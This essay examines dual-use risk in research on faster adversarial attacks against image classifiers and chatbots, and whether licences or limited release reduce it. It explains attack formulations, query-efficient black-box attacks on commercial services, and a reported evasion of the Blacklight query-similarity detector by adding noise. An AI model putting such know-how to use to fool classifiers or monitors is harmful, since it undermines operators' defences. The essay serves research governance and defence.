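# Dual-use risk in research on faster and stronger adversarial attacks, and whether licences or limited release reduce it

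## What faster and stronger attacks are, and what can be restricted

An adversarial attack is a procedure that alters an input so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or forbidden output. For example, an attack can make an image classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, a malware detector pass a malicious file as harmless, or a chatbot answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reported more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning from 2021 to July 2024. One steady aim of the field is to reduce the resources that attacks need or make them more reliable.

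That aim has dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can serve protective and harmful ends. Engineers need good attacks to train and test more robust models, but the same attacks can help someone get malware past a filter. Some authors try to keep the benefit and reduce the danger by attaching a licence to their code or limiting who receives it. Whether that can work depends on what a "faster" or "stronger" attack gives its user, and which parts of a research result an author can withhold.

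### An example and the general problem

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows a photograph that GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies images, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. No pixel changed by more than the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, so a person sees no difference. Such patterns can also work after an image is printed. OpenAI describes altered images that researchers printed on plain paper and photographed with a smartphone, after which a classifier still mislabelled a washer as a safe.

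Nearly all attacks on image classifiers are attempts to solve one optimisation problem, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, write as

$$\max_{\Delta}\; L(x+\Delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\Delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and Δ the change that the attacker makes. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker tries to raise the loss, which ordinary training lowers. ε is the maximum size of the change, and p determines how that size is measured. With p = ∞, the limit applies to the largest change in any single pixel value, as in the panda example. With p = 2, it applies to the overall length of the change across all pixels. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, because anyone can make a classifier output "gibbon" by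 swapping in a photograph of a gibbon.

An attacker may want one particular wrong label, which is harder to get than any wrong label. Some researchers instead look for the smallest change that flips the answer. With a language model, the attacker may append text to a request to get an answer that the developer's safeguards should have blocked.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a weighted sum to propose why such a small change can have such a large effect. Suppose a model's score adds up n input values, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average magnitude m. If an attacker changes every input by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by εmn. Although ε is tiny, a standard test photograph has about 150,000 input values, so the increase can be large. They hypothesised that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

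### Holding the model, or only asking it questions

How hard the problem is depends on what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Such an attacker can compute the gradient, which shows all at once whether to increase or decrease each pixel's value to raise the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and works through the ordinary customer interface. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

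A black-box attacker works by sending queries, or requests, to the model. Some services return a confidence score for each possible label, so the attacker can tell whether a small change to the input helped. Others return only the top label, and most small changes then have no visible effect. The attacker has to find a change big enough to flip the label and then shrink it, querying at each step to find where the flip occurs. Liu and colleagues call this label-only setting the most challenging and practical one, and they tested their method on live image-labelling services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga. They compared it with only one rival attack on those services because the calls were too expensive to test more.

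The two situations are not fully separate, however. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a single altered image often fools several models with different architectures. An attacker can therefore download or train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and use the resulting image against the real target with few or no queries.

### Faster and stronger

A faster attack needs fewer queries or less computing time per success. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) counts queries for black-box attacks and gradient computations for white-box ones. An attack that takes 150 steps from each of 20 starting points needs 3,000 gradient computations per image.

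A stronger attack succeeds more often under the same limit ε. Researchers usually report this as lower robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter them within the limit. Against one hardened classifier of small images, for example, a well-tuned older attack left 44.51% accuracy and the method of Tashiro and colleagues left 44.00%, about half a percentage point lower.

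A faster attack can be weaker. The method behind the panda picture uses a single gradient computation, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that its inventors designed it to be fast rather than to find the smallest possible change. Repeating it in many small steps takes more computation but works better.

In a black-box attack, speed and strength are harder to separate because the success rate depends on how many queries the attacker can make. When Liu and colleagues allowed 50 queries per image against a common classifier, their attack succeeded on 55% of images and the best earlier one on 22.5%. At 5,000 queries, both succeeded every time. An attacker who can make thousands of queries therefore needs fewer of them with the new method but doesn't succeed more often. If the service cuts the attacker off after 50, the new method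 makes many more attacks succeed. The danger of a speed gain therefore depends a good deal on how many queries the attacker can afford and how many the service allows.

### Why defenders want the same thing

The best-known defence has an attack inside it. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

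$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta;\,x+\Delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem from above. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the average loss small even under the attacker's worst changes. Since θ changes throughout training, images altered against earlier parameters become outdated, and the engineer has to run the attack again at every training step. The attack's speed therefore affects how long training takes. With a ten-step attack, each training step takes about eleven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

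Researchers had tried training networks on attacked images, known as adversarial training, before 2014, but the attack then available was so slow that they could not experiment much. Goodfellow and colleagues presented their fast method partly as a remedy for that. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a network trained in the ordinary way misread 89.4% of attacked images, while one with adversarial training misread 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still failed on 86% to 90% of attacked images, so the defence needs an actual attack. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also attributes the fast method's use in adversarial training to its speed, because the training needs altered versions of every image in the training set.

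Goodfellow and colleagues measured the 17.9% with the same one-step attack they had used in training, and a better attack might have done more damage.

Defenders have another reason to want strong attacks. If an attack fails on an image, the model may be robust there, or the attack may have missed a change that would have worked. Robust accuracy measured with any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and it can be far too high. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, cut the success rate of the attacks of its day from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three new attacks that succeeded every time, on networks with the defence and without it. Anyone who had deployed distilled networks because of the 0.5% figure would have mistaken the weakness of the earlier attacks for robustness.

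NIST notes that common machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proof that some cryptography has, so the evidence for most defences is only that they seem to work, and new attacks may defeat them. In their impact statement, which discusses the work's possible effects on society, Tashiro and colleagues wrote that malicious users could put their research to harmful use, but also that strong attacks are necessary for building robust models.

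That defence of publication is sound, but it applies to some kinds of speed more than others. An engineer training a model can compute its gradients directly, so an attack that saves queries does little for adversarial training. Its defensive value is in testing, which is the stronger argument for publishing it. An outside auditor may have only query access to a commercial service, and some defences can only be tested with queries. Blacklight, for instance, is designed to detect suspiciously similar requests, so a tester has to send such requests to find out whether it does.

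### What a team can release

A research team can publish its result in pieces. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, drew a scale that runs from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode, to source code with trained models and tutorials. The less a team shares, the more skill and computing power other people need to reproduce the result. That holds back misuse, and it slows legitimate research as well. For attacks one can draw the scale a little finer, from least to most usable:

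- The idea, for example that many tiny nudges add up in a nearly linear model. A specialist may be able to rebuild a working attack from that much. Most people cannot.
- The full paper, with the algorithm, the proofs and the test results. The reader still has to write the program and find out why it does not work the first time.
- The code. Brundage and colleagues observe that many groups publish code without the settings that make it perform well, so even this step has degrees.
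- Trained weights, the numbers that a model has learned. They matter here because a downloaded model can stand in for a target that the attacker cannot inspect. Tashiro and colleagues used four ready-made classifiers in this way.
- A packaged tool. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents a library in which the user picks a published attack by name and sets a number for the size of the change. Packaging can even improve an attack: Tashiro and colleagues ran one older method from a library called Foolbox because that version was more efficient than the original.
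- A hosted service, to which the user sends an input and from which the user gets a result back, without ever seeing the code.

The hosted service is an exception to the trade-off between usefulness and control. It requires the least skill to use, yet the supplier keeps the most control over it and can log requests, cap them or shut the service down. Nobody can recall a paper or a public code repository. Every kind of restriction is also limited by counterfactual possession, the case in which an attacker or defender would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. For example, withholding code from someone who can write it in a week delays them by only a week.

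### Licences and limited release

Liu and colleagues promise in their ethics section to publish their attack code "with a responsible usage license". They give no terms there, and they put the code, data and model weights in a public repository. "Licence" has three different meanings in this debate, and readers have to guess which one applies.

A use-restriction licence, also called a behavioural-use or Responsible AI licence, is a copyright licence that lets anyone use code or a model for any purpose except those listed. Anyone can still download the material, so the restrictions depend on the law and on users' willingness to comply. Liu and colleagues presumably mean this kind of licence, since a public repository does not screen who downloads from it.

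A vetted licence is permission that a supplier gives a customer after checking who the customer is. Some makers of offensive security tools, which simulate intrusions so that an organisation can test its defences, sell them this way.

A state licence is permission that a government requires, for example before a company exports a tool. Brundage and colleagues are wary of such controls, citing the trouble governments had controlling cryptographic algorithms and network security tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on export controls. Like cryptographic algorithms, AI algorithms are hard to control because they are immaterial, run on general-purpose hardware, and can be used to protect as well as to harm.

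Limited release means giving code, a model or details only to selected people, or to everyone after a delay. It overlaps with the vetted licence, because someone has to select the recipients, but it need not involve a contract or a sale. Brundage and colleagues discuss several forms. A team can share with a fixed group of organisations that meet conditions such as good information security. It can withhold the whole result until defences exist. It can publish a proof of concept but not the fully working version, as is common in computer security, or offer hosted access without revealing the technical details.

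Another option is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers first tell those who can fix a weakness and publish it later. This works well for ordinary software, where the vendor writes a patch during the delay. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues asked what the equivalent of patching would be for an AI system. Liu and colleagues judged the standard procedure "less applicable" to their attack because it exploits a general susceptibility of neural networks rather than a particular bug, though they said they were notifying the vendors anyway. Their judgement is reasonable, because no patch would make a vendor's classifier immune, although a vendor with advance notice can tighten query limits or watch for telltale patterns of requests.

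## What authors and conferences say about the risk

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, began requiring every submission to include a statement of "potential broader impact" that covered ethical aspects and positive and negative outcomes. Researchers who built attacks therefore had to write something about misuse.

Impact statements are evidence of what authors believe and intend. An author who writes that criminals could use an attack probably believes it, or at least believes that reviewers want to read it, and one who promises a licence probably means to attach it. But authors write these statements before publication, when they can't yet report what others did with the work, and even a sincere promise may have no effect.

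### What the NeurIPS 2020 authors wrote

Albert and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, studied the first year's statements. They searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for strings such as "adversar", "robust" and "poison", but excluded the phrase "generative adversarial", which refers to an image-generation technique unrelated to security. They inspected the remaining 154 papers and kept 91, which covered altered inputs, poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), model stealing (copying a model by querying it) and defences against these. They left out papers on attacks that reveal whose data a model learned from.

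All four researchers first read most of the 16 papers the conference had selected as spotlights and turned the themes they noticed into a list of questions. All four then answered the questions for each spotlight paper, and two of them, assigned at random, answered them for each of the other 75. They argued over disagreements until they reached consensus. They dropped one planned question, whether a statement assumed that technology is neutral, because it was too hard to judge reliably.

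Of the 91 papers, 88 had a statement. The other three described the work as theoretical or without foreseeable consequences for society, although the conference's senior reviewers had discussed how those papers might benefit the field.

| What the statement did | Number out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Mainly restated conclusions or future work | 58 |
| Named at least one negative impact | 45 |
| Named a security risk | 23 |
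| Named another harm to society | 13 |
| Named harms of the wider field | 13 |
| Named environmental harm | 5 |
| Gave an example of how people might use the work | 36 |
| Cited other work | 28 |
| Discussed the paper's limitations | 22 |
| Discussed the ethics of doing the research | 5 |

The usual security worry was that adversaries would use a published attack. Tashiro and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the same conference, raised this worry and also defended strong attacks.

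The sample mixes attack papers with defence papers, and the published figures don't separate them, so the 23 don't show that three quarters of attack researchers ignored misuse. Someone who has built a defence has much less reason to warn that criminals will use it. The 58 statements that mainly restated conclusions are more informative, because any author could have gone further, whether the paper presented an attack or a defence. Most authors evidently didn't think about a new subject just because the conference required them to write a paragraph on it.

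The study's list of questions also did not cover licences or limited release, so its results don't show how many authors in 2020 proposed either.

### Who counts as an attacker

Albert and colleagues were less worried about careless statements than about the assumption that attackers are bad and defenders are good. Of the 88 statements, 38 made this assumption, often by calling the users of attacks "malicious" or "malevolent". Only 8 rejected it, and 42 gave no basis for a judgement. Even more statements, 62, made the related assumption that robustness is desirable in itself, whatever the system is for, and 11 did not.

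The objection is that some machine-learning systems deserve to fail. A government may use face recognition to follow protesters, or a lender may use a credit model that treats some applicants unfairly. The people affected can use adversarial attacks to defend themselves. *Adversarial for Good?* cites several tools built on this idea. Some alter a photograph so that face recognition fails on it, and others do the same for voice recognition. A third kind lets people release information about themselves while preventing a model from inferring private attributes from it. There are also proposals to correct unfair outcomes from outside when the operator won't change the system. An earlier paper, *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney, Schneier and Kumar, 2020), adds auditing uses, such as testing a model for bias or for training data taken without consent.

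Albert and colleagues say that work of this kind comes almost entirely from outside the core of the field, and they blame the field's values. They also recorded who paid for the 91 papers. Military funders supported 32, other government bodies 60 and industry 28, and many papers had more than one source. They note that authors generally did not discuss how funding might affect the impact of their work, but they don't claim that funding determines the results.

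A licence against misuse needs to define misuse. A clause forbidding users to evade identification systems would cover both a burglar and a protester, while one forbidding only "malicious" evasion would require someone to decide which of them is malicious. On that question, 38 statements apparently favour the system's operator without discussing it. Vetting could be worse for the protester, who has no employer or university to vouch for her.

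Still, the objection applies to some targets much more than others. Few people have a good reason to get malware past a hospital's filter, so an author who calls that attacker malicious shows little bias. Publishing every attack also doesn't necessarily help the weak, since a tool that hides a protester from a camera can hide a fugitive too.

In one of the statements, Yang and co-authors wrote in 2020 that no technique for improving robustness "can be applied only to positive-impact applications". The same is true of attacks, and this is the basic difficulty with writing restrictions into a licence. Albert and colleagues credit Yang and co-authors with seeing that the value of robustness depends on context, but reject the suggestion that the technology is therefore neutral. They argue that a method that speeds up the processing of large datasets is open to everyone but mostly benefits those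 who have large datasets.

### Promises of a responsible licence

Statements in two more recent papers go a step beyond naming the risk and defending the research. Both add a licence.

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, generated new pictures of a subject instead of slightly changing an existing picture, as attackers usually do. In one example, they started with a handful of photographs of a particular corgi, used an image generator to produce 30 more in varied poses and places, and tuned a second generator on the whole set. They then steered the second generator towards pictures that a classifier would give a chosen wrong label. A person sees the same corgi in a new setting. The adversarial part is hidden in the pose, viewpoint or background, and there is no original to compare the picture with.

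With full access to the classifier, the method succeeded in 97.8% of 780 attempts when the researchers kept the best of ten pictures for each. The best earlier method they tested reached 84.2%. The results were far weaker against classifiers that the researchers had not used to make the pictures. The highest success rate was 11.5%, even when a success only required the chosen label to be among a model's top five guesses.

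The ethics statement warns that people could use such attacks to evade "security-sensitive image classifiers" or manipulate safety-critical systems. Going by those figures, the warning applies much more to an attacker who has a copy of the classifier than to one who can only use it as a customer. The statement says the team addressed the risk by discussing countermeasures, including adversarial training and detectors for AI-generated images, and by releasing the code and data "strictly for research purposes, under licenses that encourage responsible use".

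That last sentence contains two different licence terms. A licence for research purposes only would exclude a company's product team as well as a criminal, but one that merely encourages responsible use would exclude nobody. The ethics statement doesn't name the licence, so readers can't tell from it which uses are allowed. The reproducibility statement does give the exact Creative Commons licence of the photographs the team started from, though.

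In the reproducibility statement, the team also promises the full source code at a public address, with all the settings and the scripts for preparing the data, tuning the models and generating the adversarial images. Good scientific practice requires that much detail, but the detail also makes the attack easier to reuse. The licence is the only restriction their ethics statement places on the code.

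In January 2026, Liu and colleagues promised a licence for their query-saving attack, but they were no clearer about which uses it would allow. Neither ethics statement proposes withholding the code, delaying its release or giving it only to people the authors have checked.

Liu and colleagues describe the danger most clearly in their results. They report that their attack needs only 10 to 20 queries on commercial image services, and write that the lower cost exposes those services to "low-budget adversaries". They conclude that the services urgently need better defences. Their abstract also presents as an achievement that the attack escaped Blacklight, which detects suspiciously similar queries, every time. They achieved this by adding random noise to the search so that successive queries no longer looked alike. Operators who rely on Blacklight need to know that it can fail in this way,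 but attackers can learn it from the same abstract.

News of the benefits tends to spread further than the warnings. The GenAI Hub's *Hub researchers use concept-based attack to stress test AI safety*, a news item from the British research programme behind the corgi method, introduces the method as a way of testing AI safety. It also describes the method as tricking generative models into making mistakes, whereas in the paper the attacker uses a generative model to fool image classifiers.

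Two papers are too few to establish a trend since 2020, but they show that authors sometimes offer a promised licence as a safeguard even when it contains very little.

### What the conferences ask for

NeurIPS has since replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. It asks authors to discuss harmful uses if their work has a direct path to them, and suggests remedies such as publishing defences along with attacks, or gated release, in which people must meet conditions before they get a model. It also asks what safeguards authors have put in place for models and data with a high risk of misuse.

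The checklist makes an exception for general-purpose advances. Authors needn't warn that a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks could help someone train a deepfake generator more quickly. This is sensible, since otherwise every paper on faster training would repeat the same warnings. But finding an adversarial attack is also an optimisation problem, and much of the progress in attacks comes from better search methods. Someone who invents such a method could present it as generic optimisation and say nothing about misuse.

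The checklist's exception shouldn't cover a researcher who has tested a method on commercial image services and reported how often it fooled them, because that work already shows a direct path to misuse. It is harder to judge a general search method that its inventor tests on several problems, only one of which is an attack. The checklist leaves much of that judgement to the author, and an author who wants the paper accepted has little reason to dwell on the risk.

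Security conferences favour release more strongly. USENIX Security, one of the leading ones, expects authors to share their artefacts, meaning the code, data and other materials behind a result, and to justify any decision not to. The policy has a sound basis, because mistakes about how well a defence works last longer when outsiders can't run the code. Defensive distillation, for example, looked excellent until Carlini and Wagner tested it properly. The policy also makes release the default for dangerous programs, so authors must justify withholding one but not publishing it.

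The form on which USENIX authors describe their artefacts has a heading for security, privacy and ethical concerns. Its purpose is to warn reviewers about dangers in running the program, such as damage to their machines. A researcher who builds a tool to defeat classifiers can truthfully answer that there are none, because running it on public test images harms nobody.

These two sets of expectations may explain why authors like responsible-use licences. A licence lets them follow the openness rules by putting the code in a public archive, and still report a safeguard in the ethics section. Limited release would be a stronger safeguard to report, but it makes the open-science section harder to write. Someone also has to read requests and decide who qualifies, even after the student who wrote the code has graduated.

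### More attacks than defences

Conferences also influence what researchers choose to work on. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Youqian Zhang (2026) argues that the field rewards people more for finding weaknesses than for fixing them. The evidence is a May 2026 count of papers cited in 16 reviews that aim to organise a field's knowledge. With duplicates removed, there were 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 (189 to 90) among cited papers from security conferences and journals, and 1.12 to 1 among those from AI venues.

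Each paper was labelled by its main contribution. It counted as an attack if it found, demonstrated, improved or evaluated a way to exploit a weakness, and as a defence if it prevented, detected, reduced or certified against one. Surveys, datasets and papers that were not mainly one or the other were excluded. Labels were based on the title and the review's description of the paper, and the abstract was consulted only when these were unclear.

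The ratio of attack papers to defence papers varied widely between conferences. It was 3.5 at USENIX Security and 3 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. At NeurIPS it was 0.82, so a good share of the papers in the 2020 impact-statement study were probably about defences. Computer vision, where serious study of altered images began, had higher ratios, with 4.64 at CVPR and 17 at ECCV, two of its main conferences.

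These are counts of what reviewers chose to cite, as Zhang acknowledges, so they measure the field's output only indirectly. The overall ratio depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. Before duplicates are removed, the 16 reviews cite 787 attacks and 563 defences, or 1.40 to 1. A single review of black-box attacks supplies 172 of those attacks and only 5 of the defences, and without it the ratio falls to 1.10. Without a review of certified robustness, a family of defences with mathematical guarantees, it rises to 1.92. The finding that more reviews lean towards attacks than towards defences depends less on any single review, though Zhang gives the number as 11 of 16 in the text and the appendix counts give 12.

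A second set of 21 surveys gave a similar result. Zhang could calculate a ratio for 15 of them, and the average was 2.15 attack papers per defence paper. But the ratio varied widely between topics, from about 0.3 to more than 5.

Zhang's labels also depend on a judgement that Albert and colleagues objected to, which is that tools against face recognition count as attacks because they work by defeating a recognition system. One of the 16 reviews covers such tools and contributes 48 attack papers. Someone who sees the tools as protection for the person in the photograph would count those 48 as defence papers, which would lower the overall ratio from 1.40 to 1.21.

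Zhang offers several explanations for the imbalance between attack and defence research, which may be modest. An attack paper has to show only one failure on one system under conditions the author picks, while a defence paper has to show that a system withstands many attacks, including ones designed to get around the defence, without becoming slow or inaccurate. Each new language model also gives attack researchers a new target to write about. Building a working defence may require changes to hardware or to a company's production systems, which a university group can't easily make. Companies that build defences often keep them secret, so some of the missing work may exist but be unpublished.

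The easier standard for attacks encourages researchers to publish more of them, but it also means that many published attacks are less dangerous than they look. The number of attack papers is therefore a poor guide to the number of attacks that would work in practice. For instance, some attacks reconstruct private training data from the updates that participants send when they train a model together. These attacks are often strongest when each update comes from a single training example, whereas a realistic update would usually combine many.

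Zhang discusses two opposing views at length. According to one, the imbalance is healthy because a field has to learn how systems fail before it can protect them, and defences built too early give false comfort. Zhang accepts this for young topics but answers that researchers have studied some topics, such as altered images, for many years. If attacks dominated only because the field was young, the gap should have closed as the field matured. Instead, the gap opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021. This reply is reasonable for the years up to 2021. The gap appears to narrow after 2022, but reviews take time to write and cite few recent papers, so the count can't show what has happened since. A topic's age is also an uncertain guide when its defences keep breaking, because the work of breaking them counts as attack research.

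The other opposing view is that enough defences have been published but too few are used in real systems, because they cost money, slow the systems down or need new equipment. On this view, more defence papers would do little good. Zhang largely concedes the point and widens the proposal to include engineering, maintenance and ways for companies to share what they have learned, but insists that the rest of the field cannot examine or build on secret defences.

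Zhang explicitly declines to argue for publishing fewer attacks, and the paper doesn't specify which incentives should change. One candidate would be the NeurIPS suggestion of publishing a defence together with an attack. But that would make an attack paper considerably more work, and for some weaknesses nobody yet knows a working defence.

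## Theory: when publication helps attackers more than defenders

People who defend the publication of attacks usually assume that defenders will gain more from it than attackers. This is often true for ordinary software, because a published flaw tends to get repaired. When no repair is available, the assumption has to be justified, and scholars of law, politics and AI governance have developed theories of when it holds. These theories identify which facts matter and how they combine, but the facts themselves have to be established separately.

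### Two slogans about secrecy

Peter Swire, a US law professor, told a mailing list of security specialists in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004) that two slogans about secrecy are often wrong. Advocates of open-source software say that there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on keeping the design secret. Soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire tried to work out when each is true.

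Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* outlines Swire's model. The model's two variables are how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Each can be low or high, which gives four cases that Swire named.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

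Publication is plainly right in the open-source case, plainly wrong in the military case, and hardly matters in the public-domain case. A faster attack on image classifiers seems to belong in the information-sharing case, where publication helps both attackers and defenders and someone has to weigh one gain against the other. But a small improvement on a well-known method is close to the public-domain case, and an attack is close to the military case if defenders can neither fix the weakness it exploits nor use the attack in training.

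Swire attributes the difference between soldiers and programmers mainly to the number of tries an attacker gets. Hidden booby traps around a base work well against the first soldiers who walk into them. Secrecy helps much less when an attacker can easily come back and learn from each failure, as with a firewall. In the mailing-list discussion, Dave Aitel, a security specialist, argued that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't so when the program is on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access (quoted in Aitel, 2004, *Re: Security & Obscurity*). An attacker who has a copy of an image classifier differs in the same way from one who can only send it queries.

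Swire's model also has a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure*, a blog post about the draft, calls the model semi-mathematical because it ranks such variables as high or low without giving them numbers. Classifiers allow a little more precision. A service that returns confidence scores reveals more per query than one that returns only a label, so the operator partly controls L. An attack that needs fewer queries raises L by making better use of the same answers.

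Swire was mostly concerned with defenders who keep quiet about their own systems, whereas a researcher with a new attack has to decide whether to reveal a method that works on other people's systems. His point about repeated tries still applies in part, because anyone can download a classifier and easily test many attack ideas on it. Farber (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, passed on a letter from another reader, David Byrden, who complained that Swire's model treats disclosure as all or nothing. That is a serious gap for attack research, where a team can publish a paper and withhold the code.

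### What attackers gain

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks Swire's two variables into smaller factors and applies them to different kinds of release. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it during the argument over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages. Both OpenAI and its critics were borrowing their reasoning from software security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that it applied to AI.

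Their first factor is counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, either through their own research or by learning from each other. The more likely this is, the less a publication adds to what attackers know.

Attackers of image classifiers already have plenty of published methods, some of them in free libraries, but Liu and colleagues added one that succeeds with far fewer queries. Finding it took specialists in optimisation, so an ordinary fraudster probably wouldn't have found it, though a state intelligence service might have. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against basing the whole argument on such a capable attacker, since most wrongdoers have much less talent and computing power.

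To use a paper, attackers must also notice it, understand it and have whatever else the harm requires. Papers on query-saving attacks are hard to understand without the mathematical background. Published code removes that difficulty, but a criminal with a working program still needs accounts on the target service, images worth altering and a way to profit when the classifier mislabels them.

Shevlane and Dafoe's factors include transferability, meaning how easily knowledge produced for one side can serve the other. Attackers can learn from a published detector what to avoid, as Liu and colleagues did from Blacklight. Knowledge transfers less well from attack to defence when an attack only reduces the number of queries needed, because such an attack does little for adversarial training.

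### The Goldilocks zone

Publication makes no difference to someone too unskilled to use a result, or to someone skilled enough to discover it independently. It makes the most difference to people in between, and Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone.

The width of the zone depends on the knowledge. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, hardly any attacker would have made it independently, so the zone extends to the top of the scale of ability. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the Einstein case. The "script kiddie" case is named after the hackers' term for someone who runs other people's programs without understanding them. In this case, almost anyone can use the knowledge, as with ready-made code for breaking into a program, so the zone extends down the scale.

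A single paper can contain several kinds of knowledge, each most useful to people with a different level of skill. The algorithm for a faster attack most helps a competent programmer with some training in machine learning, who could implement it in a few weeks but would never have thought of it. The code most helps someone who can run a script and change its settings. Publishing the paper without the code hinders the script user but does little to stop the programmer. Even the script user may not be hindered for long, because, as Shevlane and Dafoe note, a publication often leads to further work that makes the result easier to apply.

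Defenders differ in ability too. A large platform can implement the attack from the paper and test its own classifier. A small company that bought its classifier from a supplier may have nobody who can do this, so a packaged tool would help it a lot. Withholding the code therefore hinders the least skilled defenders as well as the least skilled attackers.

### What defenders gain

Counterfactual possession applies to defenders as well. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the defenders vary from case to case. Where they are large technology companies with many AI researchers, they are probably the most likely to have found the result independently. Publication can also alert defenders to a danger, but only if they didn't already know of it. Researchers have publicly warned since at least 2014 that tiny changes can fool classifiers, so another general warning adds very little. An operator does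 learn something new from a report that a particular detector fails, or that 10 to 20 queries are enough to attack a commercial service.

The next factor is how many more people will work on a solution because of the publication. An attack paper draws other researchers to the subject, but some of them will build another attack. Zhang counted more attack papers than defence papers, which suggests that more attention to a subject doesn't necessarily lead to better defences.

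More people working on a problem will help only if it has a solution. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the weakness is fundamental to the system or a superficial change could remove it, whether defenders can detect the attack, and whether the attack is powerful enough to overwhelm any defence. The weakness of image classifiers looks fundamental, because adversarial training reduces it without removing it. Detection is more promising, because an attacker who needs many queries may leave a pattern. But a faster attack leaves fewer queries to inspect, which weakens this defence. Limits on queries are easy to impose and do help, as long as attackers can't open more accounts and honest customers don't need more than the limit.

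The last factor is how difficult and expensive it is to get a fix to everyone who needs it. The operator of a hosted classifier can replace the model once and protect every customer on the same day. Distributing a fix is harder when the classifier is built into cameras or cars, or when thousands of people have downloaded the weights. Replacing the model is also expensive if it requires adversarial training.

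Shevlane and Dafoe compare several fields to show how much these factors vary. A software company can often write a patch that completely removes a flaw within weeks, then send it to users over the internet. In 2003, by contrast, a computer-security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Fixing the flaw meant replacing master-key systems lock by lock, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is worse still, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help people protect themselves against nuclear weapons.

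A faster attack on a hosted classifier poses almost the opposite problem to the master key, because the classifier's operator could distribute a remedy easily but doesn't have a complete one. Unlike the centrifuge, the attack also lets defenders measure how weak the classifier is, and an operator who knows this may decide not to rely on it for anything important.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. For example, criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which nobody can patch. This reason doesn't apply well to attacks on image classifiers, which exploit a digital system with an identifiable operator. The case for caution about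 publishing those attacks has to rest on the lack of a complete technical fix, so it is weaker wherever a partial fix, such as a query limit, works well enough.

### When both sides are searching

In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) study when a government should publish information that might help terrorists, and reach a more favourable view of openness. They distinguish three kinds of information. Organisational information concerns how terrorist groups work. Target-specific information reveals a known weakness at a known place. General information reveals no weakness directly, but people can analyse it to find one.

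The model for general information is a race in which the government and the terrorists both search a finite set of targets, the government to protect them and the terrorists to attack them. Publication speeds up both searches. A longer search may lead the terrorists to a better target, but it also gives the government more time to protect what it finds, so at some point the terrorists do best to stop and attack. If the government's side searches much faster, searching may not be worthwhile for the terrorists at all, and they will attack sooner and hit valuable targets less often. Publication can therefore reduce the government's losses even though it helps the terrorists find targets.

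One of their examples concerns a US border programme that used fingerprints to identify known terrorists. Two researchers used published performance figures for fingerprint readers to show that a terrorist could slip through by lowering the quality of his prints. They also found that taking prints from more fingers of anyone with poor prints would solve the problem, even if terrorists knew about the remedy. The programme's managers had never considered the trick, so they had no reason to show the figures privately to those researchers.

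A faster attack resembles general information, since it helps anyone find inputs that a classifier gets wrong. But the model's result depends on the assumptions that the government can protect a target once it has found it and that the targets eventually run out. Both assumptions fit classifiers badly. An engineer who finds an altered image that fools a classifier can add it to the training set, but there are far too many such images to list, and the next one may still work. Better searching therefore helps the defender less here than it did at the border.

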